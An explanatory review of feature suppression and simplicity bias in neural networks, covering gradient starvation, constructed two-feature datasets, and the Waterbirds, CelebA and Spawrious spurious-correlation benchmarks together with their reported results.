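# Transfer of synthetic feature-suppression findings to natural data and pretrained models

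## Constructed datasets with two predictive features, and what they found

Feature suppression is a training failure that can occur when two properties of a neural network's input both predict the right answer. The network learns the easier property, and the harder one fades from its internal representation or never forms there. Most of the direct evidence comes from constructed datasets, where researchers know which properties predict the answer, how reliably they do so, and roughly how hard each is to learn. Two early demonstrations are *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) and *What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020). Researchers still disagree about how far the result holds for ordinary photographs and text, and for large pretrained models.

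One example is a network that sorts photographs of birds into water birds and land birds. Each training photograph has a label, the correct answer, and most of the water birds happen to stand in front of water. A feature is any property of the input that helps predict the label. Here, the bird's shape and the background are both features. Shape defines the label and stays reliable wherever the photograph is taken, so it is the core feature. Background predicts the label in the training photographs but fails for a duck on a lawn, so it is a spurious feature. A feature's predictivity is how often it alone gives the right label in the training data. Difficulty is separate from predictivity and describes how quickly a given model learns a feature. The model learns easy features quickly and hard ones slowly, and the core feature can be either.

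Standard training, also called empirical risk minimization, adjusts the network's weights in small steps to lower its average loss on the training photographs. The loss is a penalty for wrong or unsure answers. This procedure does not correct for the scarcity of ducks on lawns. If the background alone gives the right answer 95% of the time, a network that responds only to the background already has a low loss.

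Simplicity bias is the tendency of networks trained with gradient-based methods to rely on features that need a simpler function. Many people attribute it to stochastic gradient descent, the usual procedure for adjusting a network's weights. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) instead cites work on untrained networks, which found that the architecture alone can account for the bias. It also identifies the ReLU, a common activation function, as critical to the bias in typical architectures. The cause is therefore less settled than the definition might suggest.

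### What a network uses and what it represents

Reliance is how much a network's predictions change when someone alters a feature or makes it uninformative. For example, if pasting the duck onto a forest scene changes the network's answer to "land bird", the network relied on the background.

Each layer of the network turns an image into a list of numbers, called the layer's representation of the image. To measure how decodable the bird's shape is at a given layer, researchers freeze the network, collect the layer's representations of many images, and train a linear classifier (a probe) to predict the shape from them. The probe's accuracy is the decodability of shape at that layer.

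A network may classify by background alone even when a probe can recover bird shape almost perfectly from its last hidden layer. The network then represents shape but does not use it, and refitting the output layer on better data might be enough to change that. If the probe also fails, a refitted output layer has little shape information to use. Feature suppression is therefore a stronger finding than lack of reliance on a feature, because it requires that the representation has lost the feature or holds it only weakly.

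In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a small network to compute two independent features through separate outputs. The easy feature was the value of a single input, and the hard one was the parity of four others (whether an odd number of them were switched on). By the end of training, the network computed both perfectly on new data. Yet the easy feature accounted for far more of the variation in the final hidden layer, and its share kept growing long after the network had learned it. Training the network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap, but the easy feature still accounted for more of the variation. A feature's small share of the variation therefore does not by itself show that the network failed to learn it.

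### Why an easy feature can starve a hard one

The usual explanation for suppression starts from the loss function. For a choice between two classes, the network outputs one score, positive for one class and negative for the other. The margin, $m$, is this score multiplied by +1 or −1 according to the true label, so it is positive when the network is right and large when it is confidently right. The cross-entropy loss on that example is $\log(1+e^{-m})$. Its slope has size $1/(1+e^{m})$, and this factor multiplies every weight update that the example contributes. The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) derives the gradient for the simplest case, logistic regression, where it is the prediction error times the feature's value.

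| Margin | Probability given to the right label | Gradient factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.5 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.27 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.047 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.00005 |

An example with a margin of 5 moves the weights about 75 times less than at the start of training. The reduction is the same whichever feature produced the margin, so once the model has fitted an example using the easy feature, that example contributes almost nothing to learning the hard one.

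In a linear model with two predictive features, the easier one can supply nearly all of the margin. Suppose both features always agree with the label, but the easy one takes the values +5 and −5 and the hard one +1 and −1. Starting from zero, gradient descent grows the two weights in the ratio 5 to 1, so their contributions to the margin are in the ratio 25 to 1. When the margin reaches 5, the easy feature supplies 4.81 of it and the hard feature 0.19. Increasing the margin from 5 to 10 takes more than 140 times as much training as reaching 5 did, and raises the hard feature's contribution only to 0.38. Trained alone, the hard feature would also have reached a margin of 5, but 26 times more slowly.

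In this toy model, the hard feature ends up weak but still present. Without the easy feature, the remaining 0.19 still has the right sign and gives a confidence of 55%. When the easy feature is reversed, its 4.81 far outweighs this correct signal. A deep network may well learn a hard feature even more weakly, because it has to build the feature over several layers before getting any signal from it, and the gradient may fade before the network makes any progress.

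Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) formally defined this effect in *Gradient Starvation*. They studied very wide networks, whose output stays approximately linear in the weights during training, and split what such a network learns into independent directions, each with a strength that depends on the data and the starting network. One direction starves another if increasing the strength of the first lowers the network's final response to the second. They proved that this happens for two directions of unequal strength whose learning is slightly coupled, under cross-entropy loss with a penalty on large weights. The definition describes a stronger effect than the toy calculation above, because strengthening the easy feature must reduce the network's final response to the hard one. The proof covers only two classes and a linearized network, so the evidence for ordinary deep networks is experimental.

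One constructed dataset consists of points in a plane, arranged in two interleaved crescents. When no straight line could separate the classes, a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that depended on both axes. The researchers then shifted the points slightly so that a straight line could just separate the classes, by a margin of 0.1. The network learned a boundary along that gap that did not depend on the vertical axis. Longer training did not change this, and neither did dropout, batch normalization or a different optimizer.

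If fading gradients cause the problem, a training rule that keeps the scores small should ease it. Pezeshki and colleagues replaced the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large scores and tried it on handwritten digits that they had colored red or green. The task was to tell low digits from high ones. Color agreed with the label in 90% of one set of training images and 80% of another, and in only 10% of the test images. Standard training scored 23.7% on the test, while the penalized network scored 68.4%, close to the 73.0% of a network that saw only gray images. The penalized network had still learned color, but it had learned digit shape too. Because the researchers tuned the penalty with access to the test conditions, the result supports the mechanism better than it recommends a remedy. (They also applied the penalty to CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs.)

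Starvation does no damage when the easy feature stays reliable. Pezeshki and colleagues suggest that it may even help in that case, by keeping the network from fitting weaker patterns that are only noise. They illustrate the harmful case with a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move on every board. A network that learns to follow the arrows makes no errors on the book, so it has no training signal left to learn chess from, even though the games contain enough information.

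### Linear features and slabs

To avoid relying on intuition, Shah and colleagues defined a feature's simplicity as the smallest number of linear pieces a classifier needs to get the best possible accuracy from that feature alone. They built their datasets from features that each consist of a single number. For a linear feature, every positive example lies between 0.1 and 1 and every negative example between −1 and −0.1, so one cut at zero separates the classes. For a slab feature, the classes alternate along the line in separate bands, so a feature with five slabs needs four cuts and one with seven needs six.

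Each input combined these blocks into 50 numbers, typically one simple feature and 49 complex ones, each of which predicted the label perfectly. A random rotation of the data ensured that no feature lined up with just one of those numbers. A classifier that used all 50 features would have had a wide safety margin, because an attacker would need to disturb many of them at once to change its answer.

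To find out which features a trained network relied on, they used a randomization test. For each test example, they replaced one feature's value with a value drawn at random from the dataset and left the label and everything else unchanged. The new values look normal but carry no information about the label. If accuracy falls to 50%, the network depended on that feature. If accuracy holds and the network's scores barely change, the network does not rely on it. They checked the scores as well because accuracy alone would miss a slight reliance that never changes the network's answer.

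Shah and colleagues measured how well the networks' scores separated the two classes using AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. Randomizing the linear feature reduced AUC to about 0.5 in fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks. Randomizing all the five-slab features together left AUC at 1.0 and the distribution of scores essentially unchanged. The same happened when the simplest feature was a five-slab one among seven-slab ones, so the simpler feature does not have to be linear. The effect also held when there were 249 complex features and only one simple one. When the simple feature was removed, networks trained on the same number of examples learned the slabs and reached 100% accuracy, so a lack of capacity does not explain the effect.

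A proof covers the case where the data have a linear feature, a three-slab feature and many inputs of pure noise, and the network has one hidden layer. After a small number of steps, the weights on the linear feature exceed those on the slab feature by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of inputs, and the slab weights have hardly moved from their random starting values. The theorem assumes hinge loss, whose gradient is exactly zero once an example passes a set margin. Under cross-entropy the gradient shrinks but never reaches zero, so the theorem describes more severe starvation than most practitioners' training would produce.

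In a further test, the complex features were better predictors than the simple one. The linear feature was blurred so that it carried no information for 10% of examples, which lowered its predictivity to 95%, while the 49 seven-slab features stayed at 100%. Shah and colleagues searched 180 combinations of training settings for each network and trained for up to 10 million updates. Test accuracy was between 94.0% and 94.9%, and randomizing the linear feature reduced accuracy to chance.

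Fading gradients do not fully explain this result. The linear feature did not help classify the examples in the blurred zone, so those examples should have kept producing strong gradients toward the slabs. But training accuracy was 98.4% to 99.9%, well above 95%. The networks had fitted most of these examples by memorizing noise instead of learning the rule that covered them all. Once memorized, these examples also stopped contributing to the gradient. In a noisier version of the data, ensembles of three, five and ten networks scored 75%, the same as single networks, because every member misclassified the same examples.

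### Digits joined to photographs

In the paper's best-known dataset, Shah and colleagues stacked an image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, on top of one from CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs. One class has a 0 above a car, and the other has a 1 above a truck, so either half of the image is enough to determine the label. The training set had 50,000 of these stacked images.

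Four standard image networks (MobileNetV2, GoogLeNet, ResNet50 and DenseNet121) reached 100% accuracy on the digit-photograph pairs. Randomizing the digits reduced their AUC to between 0.50 and 0.52, while randomizing the photographs left it at 1.00. When trained on the photographs alone, GoogLeNet reached 95.4% accuracy, so it could learn to tell cars from trucks. Other choices of digits and photographs gave the same result. So did a search for the smallest fixed disturbance that would fool DenseNet121, which placed 99.3% of the disturbance on the digit half.

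Newer training methods have not removed the effect. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, repeated the experiment with a small fully connected network and a stricter test that swaps the two digit classes instead of shuffling them. A network that relies only on digits should then always be wrong, and the error was close to 100%. Swapping cars and trucks had no effect. Using Muon, a recent optimizer that gives relatively more weight to the less prominent directions in a gradient, made no difference. This is a little surprising, because *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) shows that a simplified form of Muon removes simplicity bias in deep linear networks. A likely reason for the difference is that a linear network has no nonlinear features to learn, so Muon only has to even out the order in which the network learns its directions, which is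 easier than building a detector for trucks.

All of these tests measure reliance, so they don't show whether the networks held information about the photographs that they did not use. The evidence on that question is thinner. Yunis fitted a linear probe to the middle layers of five such networks and could tell car from truck with 65.1% accuracy, where chance is 50%. Yunis warns that this figure is probably too high, because the probe was so large that it could do some of the learning itself. There is also no figure for an untrained network, so the result doesn't show whether training removed information or failed to add any. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2024) found some evidence of removal on similar stacked images, where the network appeared to lose the random features it started with. The network also still relied on the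 digits late in training.

Yunis then trained networks in successive rounds. After each round, the method records the strongest directions in the network's weight matrices and prevents the next network from using them. In late rounds, swapping cars and trucks produced error rates above 70%, so the same architecture trained on the same data had come to depend on the photographs. Probe accuracy rose to 69.3%, but the spread of almost four points makes the gain hard to distinguish from noise.

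### Color, shape and texture

Hermann and Lampinen used probes to measure directly which features networks represent. They generated 100,000 images, each showing one of ten shapes in one of ten colors and one of ten textures, and trained two standard image networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, on selections from them. They fitted the probes on images in which the three features were unrelated, so that a probe could not identify shape from color.

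A probe could recover color, shape and texture from an untrained network at better than chance. It decoded color perfectly from AlexNet's last convolutional layer, shape less accurately and texture least accurately. A network with random weights still filters its input, and a linear classifier can detect some properties in the resulting activations.

The researchers then trained networks on data in which two features always went together, so that either one predicted the label. When color and shape were paired, color was almost perfectly decodable after training and shape much less so. When shape and texture were paired, shape was more decodable. The order was the same in ResNet-50 and AlexNet, and it matched the order of decodability in the untrained networks. This suggests that a measurement that takes little compute, made before training, can indicate which feature will be more decodable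 afterwards.

Shape also became less decodable at two of AlexNet's layers than it had been before training, even though it predicted the label perfectly. Training therefore suppressed information about shape that the random network already held. Texture became less decodable at one layer when it was paired with shape. Neither feature disappeared completely. When Hermann and Lampinen made one feature perfectly predictive and varied how often a second feature agreed with it, the second feature's decodability stayed the same or fell across most of the range, and rose slightly only when the two agreed 90% of the time.

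A second experiment tested how a network trades off a feature's difficulty against its predictivity. The network received strings of 32 ones and zeros. One half of each string contained an easy feature, which a single linear layer can extract. The other half contained a hard feature, the exclusive-or of two inputs, which no single linear layer can compute. The hard feature always agreed with the label 90% of the time, while the researchers varied the easy feature's predictivity from 50% to 100%. The network relied on the hard feature when the easy one was a poor predictor, but at 80% predictivity it already relied more on the easy feature, even though the hard one was right more often.

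Hermann and Lampinen measured reliance and decodability on the same networks and found that the two moved together in this experiment. A probe could reliably recover the hard feature only when the network was using it. A nonlinear probe did only slightly better than a linear one when both were trained on a larger set of 2,048 examples, so the linear probe was not simply missing a feature that was encoded nonlinearly. The network still encoded individual inputs but lacked the combination of them that makes up the hard feature. A probe could recover the value of a single input with around 80% accuracy, even when that input came from the half of the string that carried no information about the label.

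That combination was not decodable before training either, so in the string experiment training failed to build the hard feature. With the colored shapes, training reduced a feature that was already partly there. Both outcomes are called "suppression", but the difference matters for a network that starts with good features from earlier training. Such a network can lose an existing feature only if further training reduces it, and the string experiment is not evidence that this happens.

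### What the designs hold fixed

In most of these datasets, the easy feature correctly predicts the label in every training example. A ten-class version of the digit-and-photograph data, from *Learning an Invertible Output Mapping Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2022), keeps this property, since both halves always match the label. Other researchers have since loosened the match to 99% and 95%.

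Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a way to see why perfect correlation is a special case. They treat learning as the search for the shortest description of the labels. The total length is the cost of describing the rule, $L$, plus the number of examples, $N$, times the cost per example of the rule's errors, $D$. An easy rule has a small $L$ and a larger $D$. The hard rule becomes the better choice once

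$$N > \frac{L_{\text{hard}} - L_{\text{easy}}}{D_{\text{easy}} - D_{\text{hard}}}.$$

Suppose that the hard rule is perfect and takes 2,000 more bits to describe than the easy one. If the easy rule is right 95% of the time, encoding its errors takes about 0.29 bits per example, and the switch to the hard rule comes at roughly 7,000 examples. If the easy rule is right 99% of the time, the switch comes at about 25,000. If both rules are perfect, the easy rule has no errors to encode, so no amount of data favors the hard one. Marty and colleagues tested the idea on colored digits and found that networks switched features as the theory predicts. On this account, the size of the dataset, which the 2020 experiments mostly held constant, partly determines which feature a network learns.

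It is not clear how well the theory fits the blurred linear feature of Shah and colleagues. In their 40,000 examples, using the slabs would have saved about 4,000 bits, one for each example in the uninformative zone, but the networks did not switch to the slabs. This is consistent with the theory only if describing a seven-slab rule takes a network more than 4,000 extra bits, which nobody has measured.

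The two features in these datasets also differ widely in difficulty. Telling a handwritten zero from a one is among the easiest image classification tasks, and color in the Hermann and Lampinen images could be decoded perfectly from a network with random weights. Natural pairs of features may be closer in difficulty. There is no agreed way to measure this gap for images. Shah and colleagues count linear pieces for their numeric features, but they treat digits as simpler than photographs by analogy. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) notes a related limitation, that earlier methods of measuring simplicity bias all depended on carefully controlled datasets.

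The networks in the main experiments start from random weights, but Shah and colleagues tested other starting points in an appendix. They trained a network to use the harder seven-slab features, blended its weights with random ones in various proportions, and then trained the blends on data that also contained a linear feature. Blends that were at least half random ended up relying on the linear feature alone. Blends closer to the slab solution kept some of their reliance on slabs, though considerably less than they began with. Even a network that started exactly at the slab solution came to rely partly on the linear feature. The experiment is a very small model of pretraining, in which a network learns from a large general dataset before training on a specific task. It does not establish what happens when the earlier training is broad and long.

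Shah and colleagues only "conjecture" that the failures hold more widely across datasets and domains, and write that their conclusions "could" be justifiable more broadly. In the published NeurIPS reviews of *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), one reviewer still objected that it is always possible to construct a dataset on which a simplicity-biased algorithm fails, so constructing one proves little until someone establishes that it is realistic. The same reviewer asked whether MNIST is necessarily less complex than CIFAR-10, and raised the paper's score after the researchers argued that their data was realistic and agreed to acknowledge that the results apply to specific constructed datasets.

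Constructed datasets can establish a mechanism for feature suppression, and the mechanism here has held up across architectures, optimizers and six years of repeated experiments. They cannot establish how often natural data meet the conditions it needs. Researchers have given three answers to that question. The first is that standard training on natural data also makes networks depend on the easy feature and represent the hard one weakly or not at all. The second, which *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) summarizes from earlier work, is that networks learn the core feature despite the spurious correlation but give it too little weight, so retraining the final layer can recover it. The third is that pretraining determines which features are easy, so a ranking of features by difficulty measured in randomly initialized networks may not apply to a pretrained model at all.

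## How Waterbirds, CelebA and Spawrious are built, and what they measure

Researchers have tested these three answers mostly on a few image benchmarks. CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities, and nobody arranged the correlation in it. Waterbirds and Spawrious are semi-synthetic. Their images look realistic, but researchers chose how often the features go together, by pasting birds onto new backgrounds in Waterbirds and by generating pictures of dogs in Spawrious.

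### Waterbirds

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made Waterbirds by cutting birds out of the Caltech-UCSD Birds photographs, which come with a pixel-level outline of each bird, and pasting them onto scenes from the Places dataset. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, puffins and mallards, count as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. The water scenes show an ocean or a natural lake, and the land scenes show a bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land.

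Label and background together define four groups of training images:

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

Sagawa and colleagues report only the total, 4,795, and the size of the smallest group, the 56 waterbirds on land. The 95% rule leaves 5% of each bird type on the mismatched background, so 184 must be the number of landbirds on water (5% of 3,682), just as 56 is the number of waterbirds on land (5% of 1,113). Swapping 184 and 56 would wrongly make landbirds on water the rarest group.

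Worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy on the group where it does worst:

$$\text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_{g}\ \text{accuracy}_g .$$

A classifier that looks only at the background gets 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 training images right (95%). It misclassifies every landbird on water and every waterbird on land, so its worst-group accuracy is 0%. *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations* (2025) reports a trained model that also misclassified every waterbird on land. But a classifier that always answers "landbird" also has a worst-group accuracy of 0%, with an average accuracy of 77%, so a worst-group accuracy of 0% does not by itself prove that a model relies on the background.

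Average accuracy is harder to compare between papers than worst-group accuracy, because papers weight the groups differently. The test set has 5,794 images, according to *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023), and half of each class is on land and half on water, so the background-only classifier would get half of the images right. Sagawa and colleagues weight each group by its share of the training set, which raises that classifier's average to 95%. Mitchell, Martínez del Rincón and McLaughlin (2024), in *UnLearning from Experience to Avoid Spurious Correlations*, define the average as the plain mean over the four groups, which would give it 50%. They list their own average of 89.6% next to the 97.3% that Sagawa and colleagues reported for standard training, although only the second figure is weighted by training-set share.

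The 97.3% comes from a pretrained ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds for 300 passes through the data. Its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. It classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land, but got 40% of new waterbirds on land wrong. After a single pass, worst-group accuracy was 6.7%, close to that of the background-only classifier. With long training and a strong penalty on large weights, it was 21.3%. Reliance on the background after "standard training on Waterbirds" can therefore vary widely, depending on settings that papers often mention only in an appendix.

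Sagawa and colleagues also tried group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which gives more weight during training to whichever group currently has the highest loss. With tuned regularization, it reached 91.4% worst-group accuracy using the same images and pretrained network. The training set therefore contains enough information to classify waterbirds on land well.

Only part of the shortfall under standard training comes from the background. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation*, trained and tested a network on images with the background removed. Its worst-group accuracy was 85.6%, compared with 64.9% for standard training on the full images. Removing the background therefore recovers roughly 21 points of the 35-point shortfall. The other 14 must have another cause, such as birds that are hard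 to tell apart or landbirds outnumbering waterbirds by more than three to one.

Several correction methods scored above 85.6%, the score of Liu and colleagues' background-free network. Liu and colleagues take this as a possible sign of overfitting to the benchmark, but class imbalance could also explain it. Some of those methods correct for the imbalance, while the background-free network had standard training, which does not.

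Waterbirds also has at least one unintended regularity, which is that the birds tend to be in the center of the picture. *$A^2$* (Rammohan, Ha and Vondrick, 2026) tested a method that learns from the training images where to look. Its worst-group accuracy was 100% on the 1% of test images with the most centered birds and 81.8% on the 1% with the least centered birds. For a method that crops images using a pretrained model's attention, accuracy fell from 83.3% to 72.7%.

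### CelebA

In CelebA, the usual task is to tell blond hair from dark hair, and the spurious feature is gender, which the dataset records as male or female. Of the 162,770 training images, 1,387 show blond men, less than 1%. Sagawa and colleagues' standard training reached an average accuracy of 94.8% but a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%, and tuned group DRO raised worst-group accuracy to 88.9%. With standard training, worst-group accuracy was lower on these natural photographs than on the pasted birds of Waterbirds.

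Unlike the correlation in Waterbirds, the one in CelebA is mostly one-way. A man is very unlikely to be blond, but many of the women have dark hair too. A rule based on gender alone would label all of those women blond and fit the training data badly, so a network has to use the hair. It can still learn to require stronger evidence of blondness for a man than for a woman.

Gender also may not be the easier feature in CelebA. Hermann and Lampinen could decode color perfectly even from a random network, which suggests hair color is easy, while judging gender from a face requires combining several cues. If hair color is the easier feature, CelebA does not show an easy spurious feature suppressing a harder core feature. The rarity of blond men might explain most of the failure instead.

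Gender is also not a single visual property. Sagawa and colleagues ran group DRO on CelebA without the gender labels, using "wearing lipstick" as a substitute and adding four unrelated attributes such as eyeglasses. Accuracy on the worst of the original four groups was still 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the gender labels and 37.8% for standard training with the same weight penalty. Lipstick carries much of the same information as gender, and a network could use it, or makeup in general, without representing gender as such. These cues also overlap with the face and hair, so a researcher cannot simply crop them out. Rammohan and colleagues name CelebA as a case where their cropping method fails without an extra trained component.

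Some studies strengthen a dataset's correlation before using it. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) uses a CelebA training split altered so that gender predicts blond hair in 98% of the samples. That version is semi-synthetic in the same sense as Waterbirds, even though every image is a real photograph, and results on it provide little information about CelebA's natural correlation.

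### Spawrious

Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) generated every image in *Spawrious* with Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model. The task is to classify dogs as bulldogs, dachshunds, labradors or corgis. The prompts combined a breed with one of six settings (beach, desert, dirt, jungle, mountain or snow) and varied the dog's fur and pose and the time of day. A second model captioned each image, and the researchers discarded images whose captions lacked keywords such as "dog". The full set has 152,064 images.

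Every breed in Spawrious has the same number of images, which avoids the class imbalance found in Waterbirds. Lynch and colleagues cite earlier work in which balancing the classes was enough to remove most of the difficulty of Waterbirds and CelebA. One drawback is that a generated picture has no separate animal and background layers to swap. To exchange the backgrounds, *Inference Dynamics* (2026) outlined each dog with two segmentation models and kept only the outlines on which both agreed.

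In Spawrious's one-to-one splits, each dog breed has its own background in training. That background appears in 97% of a breed's images in one part of the training data and 87% in the other. The remaining images all share one neutral background. The test set changes which background goes with each breed. In the hard split, for example, bulldogs move from jungle to mountains, dachshunds from mountains to snow, labradors from snow to desert, and corgis from desert to jungle. If the two training parts are equal in size, the background alone gives the right breed for about 94% of the training images and none of the test images.

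The many-to-many splits tie each pair of breeds to only two backgrounds. In the hard split's training images, bulldogs and dachshunds appear only on beaches and in snow, and labradors and corgis only in mountains and deserts. The test images swap the backgrounds between the two pairs. The background identifies the pair but not the breed within it, so a background-only classifier gets just 50% of the training images right. To fit the training data, a network therefore has to learn something about the dogs, which is not true of the digit-and-photograph data. It could still learn to pick the pair from the background and the breed from the dog, which would get every training image right and every test image wrong.

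Lynch and colleagues fine-tuned networks that had already learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. With standard training, average accuracy on the shifted test images was as follows:

| Split | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one, easy | 72.2% | 77.5% |
| One-to-one, medium | 69.9% | 76.6% |
| One-to-one, hard | 65.7% | 71.3% |
| Many-to-many, easy | 72.5% | 83.8% |
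| Many-to-many, medium | 51.4% | 53.1% |
| Many-to-many, hard | 47.0% | 58.7% |

All of these numbers are far above the 0% that the background-only rule or the mixed rule would give on the hard splits, so the networks relied considerably on the dogs. They also scored 98% to 99% on test images with the training backgrounds, so the accuracy they lost came from the change of background, not from a general inability to tell the breeds apart. The larger ResNet did better on every split, but a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) pretrained on more data averaged 59.4%, below both ResNets. The difficulty names are based on how well standard training did in the researchers' own trials, not on theory. For ResNet-50, the "medium" many-to-many split was harder than the "hard" one.

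Later papers usually report worst-group accuracy. On the two hard splits, results from 2024 to 2026 include:

| Model and method | One-to-one, hard | Many-to-many, hard |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training, last layer of ResNet-18 (Mitchell and colleagues) | 39.5% | 54.9% |
| Standard training (Liu and colleagues) | 71.1% | 50.7% |
| SupER, ResNet-50 (Liu and colleagues) | 83.8% | 79.9% |
| ULE, last layer of ViT-H-14 (Mitchell and colleagues) | 85.6% | 90.0% |
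| Linear classifier on small DINOv2 (Rammohan and colleagues) | 71.7% | 25.0% |
| Linear classifier on giant DINOv2 (Rammohan and colleagues) | 77.7% | 52.4% |
| Last-layer retraining on giant DINOv2 (Rammohan and colleagues) | 89.9% | 73.9% |
| OpenCLIP, no training on Spawrious (Rammohan and colleagues) | 82.0% | 82.1% |
| OpenCLIP on crops of the image (Rammohan and colleagues) | 85.0% | 85.4% |

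SupER uses CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, to steer a network toward the parts of the image that show a dog. ULE trains two classifiers side by side and pushes one to rely on different features from the other. DINOv2 is a family of image models pretrained without labels, and the ones used here range from 21 million to 1.1 billion parameters. Last-layer retraining refits only the final linear layer on data with equal numbers of examples from each group, so it requires group labels.

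The best recent score on the one-to-one hard split, 89.9%, comes from last-layer retraining on the giant DINOv2. On the many-to-many hard split, the best result from 2026 is 85.4%, below the 90.0% that Mitchell and colleagues reached in 2024. Size helps within the DINOv2 family, where the score on the many-to-many split doubles from the smallest model to the largest. But cropping the images around the dog raised the small model's score from 25.0% to 58.1%, so the background caused much of its failure.

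The type of pretraining can matter as much as size. In *Dataset Distillation for Pre-Trained Self-Supervised Vision Models* (2025), DINOv2 reached 81% test accuracy after training on Spawrious, while MoCo-v3, another self-supervised model, reached 37%. The gap was far larger than on standard datasets.

OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, classifies an image by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a corgi". It never trained on Spawrious, so it had no chance to learn the dataset's link between corgis and deserts. Its high scores therefore do not show that it would ignore the background after fine-tuning. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) also found CLIP strongest overall on Spawrious, followed by the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-Thinking. The paper attributes this to the many dog pictures in their pretraining data and the lack of a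 strong link between these breeds and backgrounds. Birds do have such a link, and the same OpenCLIP model scores only 46.9% on the worst group of Waterbirds.

### Whether the benchmarks agree

In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) found that a method that works well on one benchmark often does not work well on others, which suggests that the benchmarks measure different things. In published results for 22 methods, last-layer retraining came first on Waterbirds and second to last on NICO++, a set of photographs of animals, plants and objects in settings such as grass, rock or dim light. Across all the methods, scores on the two were negatively correlated. Even Waterbirds and CelebA results agreed only mildly. The rankings are also not very stable. When Bell and colleagues reran the methods, LISA, which trains on blends of existing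 examples, came first on Waterbirds instead of last-layer retraining.

They proposed three tests that a benchmark should pass. Standard training should do much worse on some groups than on others. Different correction methods should get different scores. And a benchmark should agree most with the benchmarks that resemble it. To decide which ones resemble each other, they needed a measure of how much of a task's difficulty comes from the spurious correlation, and they defined

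$$K = \log \frac{P(Y \mid X, M_{\text{reweighted}})}{P(Y \mid X, M_{\text{standard}})} .$$

Here $X$ and $Y$ are the images and labels of the worst test group. The model in the denominator was trained normally. The model in the numerator has the same architecture but was trained with each example weighted in inverse proportion to the size of its group, which makes the spurious feature much less useful. A high $K$ means that the reweighted model explains the worst group much better, so the spurious correlation was hurting the standard model's performance there. A value near zero means that the correlation makes little difference, and a negative value means that reweighting made performance on that group worse.

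Bell and colleagues tested the measure by altering Waterbirds. $K$ rose when they strengthened the correlation or added noise to the birds, and fell when they added noise to the backgrounds. It stayed at 1.32 when they replaced the water and forests with city streets and farmland. $K$ thus depends on how predictive the spurious feature is and how hard each feature is to learn, which also determine the outcome on constructed data.

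| Benchmark | Images | $K$ |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Celebrity photographs | 2.39 |
| CheXpert | Chest X-rays | 1.35 |
| Waterbirds | Birds pasted onto scenes | 1.32 |
| MetaShift | Photographs of cats and dogs, indoors or outdoors | 0.18 |
| NICO++ | Photographs in varied settings | −0.47 |

Waterbirds and CelebA pass all three tests. ImageNetBG, which measures reliance on backgrounds in ImageNet photographs, fails all three because standard training does about equally well on every group. The values of $K$ also do not correspond to how natural the images are. CelebA is the most affected by its correlation and NICO++ the least, though both consist of real photographs, and the chest X-rays have almost the same $K$ as Waterbirds. On NICO++, even the best method reached only 37.8% accuracy on the worst group, so low worst-group accuracy can have causes other than a spurious feature.

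$K$ depends on both the dataset and the model. The values for the image datasets are for ResNet-50 and could be quite different for a model with other pretraining. $K$ still gives some guidance about which results carry over. For six of eight datasets, choosing the method that did best on the benchmark with the nearest $K$ worked better than choosing the method with the best average over all benchmarks, though never by much more than two points.

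Bell and colleagues also hold that nobody should use CelebA as a benchmark, however well it scores on their tests. They argue that the task, which relies on annotators' binary judgments of gender, reinforces views that could harm people who are non-binary or gender nonconforming.

### Where the comparison with constructed data could fail

| | Constructed | Semi-synthetic | Natural |
|---|---|---|---|
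| Example | Digit above a photograph | Waterbirds, Spawrious | CelebA |
| Correlation strength | Usually perfect | 95% in Waterbirds; 87% to 97%, or perfect between pairs, in Spawrious | Varies; mostly one-way in CelebA |
| Difficulty gap | Large by design | Not measured directly | Unknown, and possibly reversed in CelebA |
| Spurious features | Usually one | One intended, sometimes others | Usually several, with labels for only some |
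| Usual starting weights | Random | Pretrained | Pretrained |

The starting weights are probably the most serious difference. Mitchell and colleagues list a worst-group accuracy of 23.5% for a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds from random weights and 60.0% for a pretrained one. Last-layer retraining reaches 50.8% from random weights and about 90% with pretraining. A result from randomly initialized networks may therefore hold on Waterbirds without pretraining but fail for the pretrained networks that people fine-tune.

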